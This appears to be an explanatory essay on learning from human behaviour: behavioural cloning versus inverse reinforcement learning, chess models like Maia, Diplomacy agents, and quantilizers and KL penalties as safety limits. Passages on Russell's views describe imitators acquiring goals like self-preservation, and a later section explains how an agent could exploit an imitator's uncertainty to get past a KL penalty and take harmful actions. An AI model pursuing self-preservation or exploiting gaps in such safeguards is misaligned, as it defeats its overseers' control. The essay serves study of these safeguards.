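# Learning from what people in general do versus learning what each person wants

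## Two questions: whose behaviour is learned, and what is learned from it

AI systems often learn how to act from records of what people have done. A chatbot starts as a program that predicts the next word in text people wrote. Some driving software copies the steering of human drivers, and navigation apps learn from travellers' past trips.

Someone who builds such a system has to choose what it should learn from those records. It can learn to act as people in general do, or it can learn what one person is trying to achieve and help with that. A route-planning app could send everyone down the road that most drivers take, or it could work out that a particular driver hates motorways and choose routes that avoid them.

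Choosing between learning what people in general do and learning what each person wants mixes two questions that a designer can answer separately. The first is whose behaviour goes into the training data. A population model is fitted to the pooled behaviour or judgements of many people, and an individual model is fitted to those of one person. The second is what the system learns from the data. It may learn a policy, which is a rule that determines which action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Or it may learn a reward function, which is a numerical score for situations or outcomes that represents what someone is trying to achieve. Working systems exist for all four combinations of answers.

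| | Learns actions (a policy) | Learns goals (a reward function) |
|---|---|---|
| **From many people** | A language model in its first stage of training | Route planning in Google Maps |
| **From one person** | A robot that moves through crowds as an expert driver steered it | Scores for what a single highway driver prefers |

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to give high probability to the next word in text by a very large number of writers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that the same procedure is very common in robotics, where the data are a demonstrator's movements.

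Google's route planner also pools its data, but it learns goals. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how researchers used 110 million training routes from users' trips to infer a score for each stretch of road, so that the routes people chose would score highly. The system's best route exactly matched the driver's actual route about 50% of the time, against 43% for an older method with hand-tuned penalties.

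In the bottom row, *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot to move among pedestrians by copying what the paper describes as the actions of an expert human driver. *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI* (Biddulph, 2026) describes a far more ambitious system of the same type, a language model trained further until it can simulate one chosen person at any mental task, but this remains a proposal. Working systems that learn one person's goals are easier to find. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits a separate reward function to each of several highway drivers, and the differences between these functions help explain the drivers' decisions.

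Some cases fall between the rows. Google's team fitted separate scores for different regions of the world, and scores from one region predicted routes less well in another. The "population" here is the drivers in one region, a group larger than one person but smaller than everyone.

### Copying actions

The usual way to learn a policy from people is behavioural cloning: training a policy by supervised learning to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses that the method goes straight from situations to actions, without any explicit model of the reward. In its most common form, training adjusts the policy to make this sum as large as possible:

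$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $s_i$ is the situation in record $i$, $a_i$ is the action the person took in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, gives that action.

The sum is highest when the policy's probabilities match how often people took each action. If 70 people out of 100 did one thing and 30 did another, the best policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A policy that gave the majority action a probability of 1 would get the worst possible score, because it would give a probability of 0 to something that 30 people did.

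Behavioural cloning copies what people did without assessing whether they acted well. Foster and colleagues prove that, with enough records, the learned behaviour comes arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's, provided the family of policies being considered includes the demonstrator's own. Their proof does not assume that the demonstrator acts well, so behavioural cloning reproduces errors as faithfully as skill.

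### Inferring goals

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that would best explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn behaviour. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the inverse problem in 1964.

To get from behaviour to goals, a learner needs some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. It would be too strong to assume that people always choose what is best for them, since a single slip would then contradict the true goal outright. Most methods allow for slips, and a common assumption is that the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

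$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, $\exp$ is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every available action $a'$.

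The person chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is very large. In between, the person may take any action but is more likely to take better ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "a form of noisy optimality". If a choice has no later consequences, $Q(s,a)$ is the reward of the option, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also gives the formula in that shorter form.

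The learner uses the formula to infer a reward function from the recorded actions. For each candidate, it computes how probable those actions would be for a person with that reward function, and it favours the candidates that make them more probable. Usually several candidates fit equally well, a problem covered in a later case.

A learner can also ask. People see two items, say two answers from a chatbot, and pick the one they prefer. The standard way to turn such picks into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

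$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

Here $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of the two items, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

Two items with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and a lead of 2.2 points gives the higher-scoring item about a 90% chance of being picked. This is the same assumption as before, with only two options and $\beta$ set to 1. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The result is a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer.

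The scores can describe the preferences of a group or of one person, depending on whose comparisons the formula is fitted to. People differ in their judgements, so when their comparisons are pooled, the scores work somewhat like the outcome of a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless lists among its standard assumptions that it makes no difference which annotator did the judging. A designer can instead keep the judges separate, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each user.

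### Four learners in one canteen

Suppose 100 people pass through a canteen at lunch. Seventy take a sugary soda and the other 30 take water. Ana eats there every day, and on nine days out of ten she takes water. On the tenth day the water has run out, so she takes a soda. Four machines, one for each cell of the table, must now each give Ana a drink. Later the canteen adds an unsweetened tea.

The machine that clones the population has learned probabilities of 0.7 for soda and 0.3 for water. If it chooses at random using those probabilities, Ana gets a soda on seven days out of ten. If it always takes the most likely action, she gets one every day. When the tea arrives, the machine has no record of anyone drinking it, so this simple version never serves it. Once people start to take tea and the machine trains on the new records, its probability for tea will match how often people choose it.

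The machine that infers the population's goals fits one reward function to all 100 choices. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds of 70 to 30 mean that soda scores about 0.85 points more than water. The machine serves whatever scores highest, so Ana gets soda every day. Because it uses the same reward function for everyone, it has to treat the 30 water drinkers as people who prefer soda but chose water by mistake. If Ana's choices are in the pool, it treats her steady habit of choosing water the same way.

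Goals do let this machine predict how the tea will fare before anyone has tasted it. If the score depends only on sugar, tea scores the same as water, soda still scores highest, and Ana keeps getting soda. The formula also predicts that soda's share of the canteen will fall from 70% to about 54%, with 23% each for water and tea. That is hard to believe, because an unsweetened tea should draw mostly on people who were drinking water. The formula gives this result because it assumes that a new option takes customers from all the old ones in proportion to their shares.

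A machine that clones Ana's behaviour does much better on most days, but a lot depends on what its records contain. If they list only her drinks, the machine learns "water 90%, soda 10%" and may hand her a soda on a random day when there is plenty of water. If they also show whether water was available, it learns to serve water when there is water and soda when there is none. The next time there is no water, it serves soda even though tea is also available, because Ana took soda the last time.

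The machine that infers Ana's goals starts from the nine days on which she could have had either drink. If she had no preference, the chance of her choosing water all nine times would be about 0.2%. If she prefers water strongly enough to choose it 90% of the time, the chance is about 39%. So the machine concludes that she likes water better. It learns little from the tenth day, when water was not available, because her having soda then shows at most that she prefers soda to no drink.

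This machine serves Ana water when it can. If it has concluded that she avoids sugar, then once the tea arrives, it serves her tea on days without water. But her record also fits other explanations. She may want something cold or free, or she may just like water, and then tea could be worse than soda. The machine cannot tell from ten days of lunches which explanation is right, so a sensible machine would offer her the tea and see what she says.

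### The first case for each approach

Ana does best with the machines that learn from her alone, but the example was designed to make their job easy. For most people and most tasks, there are few records of the individual and a great many of everyone else, and a population model can act sensibly towards someone it has never met. It also stays near what people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, base their main argument about extreme risks on this. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes towards good imitation. Human behaviour varies widely, though, and includes plenty that Ana would not want. Finally, a common habit has usually been tested in practice to some extent, and may reflect knowledge that the designer lacks. Google's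 map data wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. The Google Maps system learned from the trips in its data to correct the error.

One reason to model individuals is that people differ, so a model of the average can be wrong about many of them in a consistent direction, as it was about Ana. Another is that what people do can differ from what they want. Some of the 70 soda drinkers may be trying to give up sugar and failing, and a machine that copied their behaviour would copy the failure. A machine that learned their goal could help them with it, though it would have to learn from the same imperfect behaviour. This second reason is an argument for learning goals, and it applies to groups as well as individuals, but it is strongest when the machine is supposed to help a particular person.

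### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known proposal for building machines on inferred goals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

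Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical problem they call an assistance game. In the simplest version, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible payoff and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows the robot is there and may act to teach it.

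The robot's uncertainty can give it a reason to ask before acting. Suppose that on the dry day in the canteen, the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana would like the tea. If a soda counts as 0, a tea she likes as +1 and a tea she dislikes as −1, serving the tea unasked is worth 0.2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6, because the robot can serve the soda if she says no, so asking is better unless the question itself reduces the value to her by more than 0.4. A robot that was certain about her tastes would have no reason to ask. More generally, Russell argues that a machine can safely replace its uncertainty with an average only if no further evidence about the person's preferences could ever arrive. Under suitable assumptions, similar reasoning gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off, since a person who reaches for the switch is giving it evidence about what they want.

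Russell does not expect the uncertainty to go away. In October 2026, he said that machines that know exactly what people want are an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA (2026).

Russell also criticises imitation, for a reason the canteen example left out. People in the canteen take drinks for themselves, so a machine that copied them faithfully would take a soda and keep it. Handing the drink to Ana is an extra step that the designer added. In a talk transcribed by the blog New Savanna (2023), Russell says that if he likes coffee in the morning, he wants a robot that makes him a cup, not one that drinks coffee. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that a system trained to imitate people who have goals will probably acquire such goals and pursue them for itself. In November 2026 he gave self-preservation as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning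 could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026).

Russell's view conflicts with Cohen and Hutter's less than it seems to, because a machine could imitate people well enough never to take over the world and still pick up goals that nobody wanted it to have. They disagree about how much a machine's resemblance to humans protects people as machines become more capable. Cohen and Hutter expect a more advanced imitator to imitate people more closely, while Russell expects the goals it picks up from them to become more dangerous.

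The proposal is much firmer about what to learn than about whose behaviour to learn it from. A robot that served only its owner could do a lot of harm to everyone else. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of *Human Compatible*, gives the example of an assistant that finds a legal loophole to get its owner the horn of an endangered rhino. Russell replies that the machine should take everyone's preferences into account. His open problems include how it should weigh those preferences against each other and what it should do about the preferences of people who wish others harm.

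## Board games: predicting players in general, predicting one player, and playing to win

In the canteen, a machine had to work out what Ana wanted from what she drank. Chess mostly avoids that problem because nearly everyone who plays wants to win. People played more than a billion games online in 2019, websites stored the moves, and each player has a rating that measures their strength. Computers have played better than any human since about 2005. Researchers can therefore compare three machines on the same positions: one that predicts what players in general do, one that predicts what a particular player does, and one that plays to win.

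### Predicting players of a given strength

Most chess programs look for the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a program that looks for the move a person would play. Maia uses large-scale behavioural cloning. It has the network design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but was trained on human games from the website Lichess. The researchers made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The average rating on Lichess is about 1500, and one player in ten is above 2000.

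Strong programs search through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Maia takes the position and the last six moves by each side and, without searching, outputs the move a person is most likely to make. Adding a small search made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.

They tested the nine versions on about 500,000 positions from each band. They left out the first moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and rushed moves at the end. They measured how often a program's first choice was the move the person had played. They also ran two other programs for comparison: Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, at 15 search depths, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at eight stages of its training.

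| Program | Highest accuracy | Band where it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on the 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on the 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on the 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

Chess websites often make Stockfish easier to beat by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this doesn't make it play like a weak human. Every limited version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the best version for predicting a weak player was usually the strongest one. Leela's accuracy hardly depended on the players' ratings. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia was most accurate near the rating band it had learned from, usually one band higher, and its accuracy fell steadily on either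 side.

The nine versions also have a lot in common. Any two choose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, more often than any of them agrees with Stockfish or Leela. Much of what Maia learned, including errors, is therefore common to human players across a wide range of skill. Maia predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

A model of a population can play quite differently from the people in it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest versions of Maia seem to beat the players they imitate when they always play their most likely move. Weak players make different mistakes, which cancel out when the model picks the most popular move. The version trained on 1900-rated players is clearly weaker than those players in all but the fastest games, because they plan ahead and the network copies their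 moves without searching.

Later population models are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the player's rating as an input. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on a set of 884,049 positions. On the same set, GPT-3.5, a general language model, matches 53.7%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. *Matilda* (2026), which combines a human-trained network with search, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Part of Maia-3's advantage comes from also using the previous seven positions, since a player's recent moves can reveal a plan. No model will get close to 100%, because, as *Maia-2* notes, even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

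### Predicting one player

Two players with the same rating can have very different styles, but Maia makes the same predictions for both. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to do better by modelling individual players. They expected to fail, because pooled data had worked so well in chess and elsewhere that they doubted one person's habits would add enough information to improve the predictions.

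Researchers took the version of Maia trained on the 1900 rating band and trained it further on the games of a single player, a procedure known as fine-tuning, for each of 400 players who had played at least 20,000 games. The personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the best version of Maia for that player.

The personal models also improved on perplexity, which measures how much probability a model gave to the moves people actually played. A perplexity of 2 means that the average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely moves, so lower is better. Outside the opening, the personal models had a perplexity of 1.95, against 2.15 for the population model, which means they gave the actual move a typical probability of about 51% rather than 47%.

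The personal models could also identify players, although nobody had trained them to do so. The researchers took 100 games by an unnamed player from among the 400, ran all the personal models on them, and named the player whose model predicted the moves best. This was right 98% of the time. Favourite openings explain only part of that accuracy. When the researchers used only moves after the thirtieth half-move (a half-move is one move by one side), by which point almost every position was new to the models, they still named the right player 55% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing.

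An advantage of 4 or 5 percentage points is enough to identify a player from 100 games. Those games contain roughly 4,000 moves by the player, so the player's own model predicts some 160 to 200 more moves correctly than the other models do, far more than luck would produce. The same method could reveal who is playing under a false name, a risk that McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss.

The method needs an enormous amount of data, though.

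| Games by the player | Nearest version of Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the population model, probably because it fitted chance patterns in a small sample. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. For almost everyone else, the population model was the best available in 2022.

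Tang and colleagues reduced the requirement to 20 games by using data from other players. Their system, Maia4All, is a single network in which a short list of numbers represents each player's style. They first train it on "prototypes", players with long records chosen from every level of strength. For a new player, a second network compares the player's 20 games with the prototypes and blends the numbers of the most similar ones to get the new player's starting numbers. The system then adjusts only those numbers to fit the 20 games. Accuracy rises from about 51.5% with Maia-2 to 53.2%. Fine-tuning Maia-2 on the same 20 games, without the prototypes, reaches only 51.9%.

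Maia4All describes a new player largely by which known players they resemble, so the choice between a population model and an individual model is less stark here than it looked in the canteen example. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a similar system, in which 47,800 players share one network trained on about 244 million games and each player has a separate set of style numbers.

Population models improved by about 5.5 points at predicting moves between the original Maia and Maia-3, slightly more than the gain from fine-tuning on one player in 2022. The comparison is rough because the test positions differ, but it suggests that, for predicting moves alone, improving the shared model could help about as much as learning about individuals. The two improvements can also be combined.

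Adapting models to individual players has so far helped less for the very best players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues could not get the same gains for grandmasters, perhaps because the strongest players tend to choose near-optimal moves, which leaves less room for personal habits. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%.

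Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong test of style, because it penalises a model for choosing a different move that the player might just as well have made. They instead compare the overall pattern of board changes that a player and a model produce, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. A player's own unseen games score 0.046 on average, while Maia-2 scores 0.159 and the personal models score 0.141. Adding search improves the score to 0.101, although accuracy drops to 26.3%. It is hard to accept that a model has become more like Fischer when it gets almost three-quarters of his moves wrong, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may only be smoothing out the pattern.

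In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) ran a stricter test of whether models of individual people can reproduce what happens when those people play each other. Hanna modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group, and held back all 1,609 games they had played against each other. The models then played 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairs.

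The answer depended on how Hanna built the models. One method gave the network a personal list of numbers in place of the player's rating. This brought the share of wins, draws and losses somewhat closer to the real record but barely changed the openings. The other method re-ranked the five most likely moves to suit the player. It barely changed the share of wins, draws and losses, but it cut the distance between the simulated and real mix of openings from 0.55 to 0.44, where 0 is a perfect match. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight names, the correct one gave the closest match.

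So the models captured something about these particular people, but most of the gap remained. Some of the improvement is also a side effect of small samples, since some pairs had played as few as 25 real games. Hanna cannot yet tell whether the rest of the gap comes from imperfect models or from something that arises only between two particular opponents.

### A player's mistakes and a player's goals

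Personal models are especially good at predicting their player's blunders, which is useful for helping people. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated the identification test using only serious mistakes, they named the right player 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than with all the moves. They suggest using this for coaching. A tutor could pick out the mistakes that a player's own model rates as likely and the population model rates as unlikely. Those mistakes are typical of the player, but other people avoid them, so the player can probably fix them.

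However, a coach of this kind needs more than the personal model. The model gives a high probability to any move this player tends to make, whether the move is brilliant or loses the queen, and it doesn't mark the bad moves as failures. Stockfish can identify them by measuring how far each move lowers the chance of winning, but this is a sensible way to judge moves only because the player presumably wants to win.

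Chess players usually want to win, but a father might let his daughter beat him. A good personal model would predict that he leaves his queen undefended when he plays her, and Stockfish would label the move a blunder, but neither would identify his goal. If he asked a machine to take over his side of the board, a copy of his ordinary play might beat the child, and Stockfish certainly would. Fitting his moves more closely doesn't solve this, because the same moves could come from a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. This rarely matters in chess because the goal is so widely shared, but most other activities have no rulebook that states what each person is trying to achieve.

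### Playing to win while staying close to people

Imitation produces human-like but rather weak play, and playing to win produces strong play that people find hard to follow. Jacob and colleagues looked for a way to have both. Their agents try to win, but they pay a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

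As before, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $Q$ is the expected reward of an action, while $\tau$ is the human policy, learned by behavioural cloning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from human habits. If the expected rewards are fixed, the best policy is

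$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

This is the noisy-choice formula from the canteen example with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, except that it also weights each action by how often people choose it. Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent plays B 12% of the time, hardly more than people do. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it plays B 45% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$, it plays B practically always.

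In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use a standard search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which approximates this trade-off when guided by a network trained on human games. As they expected, adding search made play stronger. With suitable settings, the combined program won more than 85% of its games against the network alone. It also predicted people more accurately. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players in the 1900 rating band, but by only 0.2 points in the 1100 band. For professional Go players, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

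McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search makes predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier work's use of ordinary chess engine settings, which are not tuned to stay close to human habits. Their result suggests that a model that combines habits with a goal can predict people better than one based on habits alone. The benefit grows with players' ratings, which makes sense because stronger players plan more.

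### The Diplomacy tournament

An agent can ignore human habits and still win at chess, but not at Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, all writing their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so allies are almost essential, although only one player can win outright. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

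An agent that learns such a game only by playing against copies of itself may settle on conventions that no human uses. For example, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that if agents invented a way to communicate among themselves, it would almost certainly not be English.

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues wrote a new planning algorithm, piKL, that uses the penalty directly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicted people about 6% better. A small penalty for departing from human behaviour therefore improved the agent's play as well as restricting it.

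Bakhtin and colleagues extended the algorithm and used it to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. When Diplodocus plans, it treats the other players as a mixture of types. Some have a high $\lambda$ and mostly follow human habits, and others have a low $\lambda$ and mostly play for advantage. Diplodocus itself plays with a low $\lambda$. It uses the model of the population mainly to predict what others will do, and much less as an example to copy.

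The researchers then organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one bot. All players were anonymous, and the humans knew that one player was a bot but not which. The researchers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Four bots played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus; DORA, which had learned only by playing itself; and BRBot, which had learned the best response to a pure imitation of humans. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or bot, who played at least five games. With seven players in each game, an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

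| Rank | Participant | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | A human | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 6 | BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The error margins are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or that the tournament alone clearly separates it from BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. DORA's training method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but DORA scored slightly less than an equal share in games with people. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which bot was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest bot and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

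All four bots had the same objective, since the rules define the score, but DORA lacked knowledge of how people play. A population model can supply that knowledge even to a machine that isn't designed to behave like an average person.

### Staying close to people as a safety measure

A chess or Diplomacy agent that maximises its score does what its designers want. In other settings, designers have to write the score or learn it from people, and the score may leave out things that matter. Staying close to human behaviour then also helps limit the damage a wrong score can do. This is partly why chatbot training uses a KL penalty.

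An early version of the safety argument comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her proposal with the example of a program built to win money on the stock market. If its score counts only money, the program has no incentive to avoid causing a crash. Taylor proposed a quantilizer as an alternative to a program that maximises its score in this way.

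A quantilizer starts from a trusted policy $\tau$, for instance the way people usually act, and a fraction $q$. It ranks actions by score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability under $\tau$, and picks one of those at random in proportion to $\tau$. With $q = 1$ it imitates $\tau$, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it turns into a maximiser.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

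$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\tau(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \tau(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}[c].$$

Suppose that one in a million of the trading plans people come up with would crash the market. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses among the best-scoring 1% of plans, so its chance of crashing the market is at most one in 10,000. If the crash plan earns the most money, a maximiser always chooses it. The designer does not need to know which plans are dangerous, because the bound holds no matter which plans cause harm or how much. Taylor also proved that no other method that guarantees such a bound achieves a higher expected score, as the post *when to use quantilization* explains.

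A quantilizer can't go far beyond what people do. Suppose an amateur finds a grandmaster's move half the time. The chance of the amateur playing a whole 40-move game at that level is then about one in a trillion. To play like that, a quantilizer would need a $q$ of about one in a trillion, and the bound on harm would be a trillion times the human level, which is no protection. Even applying a $q$ of one half to each move separately gives about the same bound, because the factor of two multiplies over 40 moves. The proposal suits tasks where doing somewhat better than people usually do is enough.

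A KL penalty is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer because it limits the average departure from human behaviour rather than the departure on each action. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, from the trusted policy. Another policy with the same divergence could choose the one-in-a-million crash plan more than a third of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In practice, the KL penalty keeps the agent close to a model that predicts a trusted person, as Maia predicts chess players, rather than to the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that when this model is a Bayesian predictor, the penalty no longer reliably controls a sufficiently advanced agent.

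Such a predictor has difficulty with new situations. It weighs many hypotheses about how the person behaves, and those that survive make similar predictions where there is plenty of data. Where there is none, their predictions differ, so the predictor has to leave some probability for actions the real person would never take. The penalty for those actions is then small, which gives an agent that gains from them a reason to seek out new situations.

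The formula for the best policy shows how much this can matter. Suppose a harmful action earns 1 point more than everything else, with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the human policy gives the action a probability of one in a trillion, the agent takes it about once in 45 million times. If an uncertain imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the agent takes it 96% of the time. Quantilizers have a similar weakness because their bound on expected harm is a multiple of the expected harm of the policy they start from, and an imitator's expected harm may be much higher than the person's.

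Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model in this way and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though they judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show it fully. Cohen, Hutter and Russell disagree about pure imitation, but they wrote this paper together. They can agree here because the danger comes from an agent that optimises a reward and looks for places where the imitator is unsure, whereas an imitator on its own has no such reward to pursue.

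Their remedy is to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Doubt about whether a person would act then becomes a reason for the agent to hold back, whereas the original principle lets the agent treat its ignorance about the person as permission. However, the agent will also often hold back from harmless things, especially in the new situations where its help might be most useful.

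A more recent proposal drops the imitation model and measures departures from a single action known to be safe, such as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives each action a score of $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $U$ is its usefulness and $\Delta$ is a penalty signal from an overseer. Suppose that no action beats the safe one by more than $B$ in usefulness, and that $\Delta$ is at least $\kappa$ for every harmful action and zero for the safe one. A harmful action's score can then exceed the safe action's by at most $B - \lambda\kappa$. If $\lambda$ is at least $B/\kappa$, no harmful action scores higher than the safe one, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of the safe action never chooses a harmful one. With $B = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a $\lambda$ of 20 is enough.

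This guarantee depends on $\kappa$ being greater than zero, which means that the overseer must react at least slightly to every harmful action. If a harmful action draws no signal, raising $\lambda$ does nothing to stop that action. The guarantee does not depend on how well anyone can predict people.

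## Driving: copying how people drive, including how they break the rules

Researchers tested Maia on positions that people had reached, so a wrong guess about one move did not affect the next. A driving program has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, since steering slightly wrong changes its next view of the road. Driving also differs from chess in that people routinely break the rules.

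### ALVINN

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces imitation learning for driving to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. Each picture was paired with the steering that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead, so this version did not yet copy a person. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second, but did badly on bends sharper than those in the pictures.

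In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau replaced the pictures with a human driver. Someone drove the van at about 4 mph for five minutes while the network learned to predict the person's steering from 30-by-32-pixel camera images. The network could then drive at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

In the earlier paper, Pomerleau had foreseen a weakness in this kind of training. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the records contain no examples of steering back from the edge. The network was bound to drift sometimes, and it had not been trained to recover.

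Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, and adjusted the driver's steering to make up for the shift. To adjust the steering, Pomerleau had to assume that the driver would want to return to the original path, so even the first cloned driver relied on a small assumption about the person's goal.

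### How small errors add up

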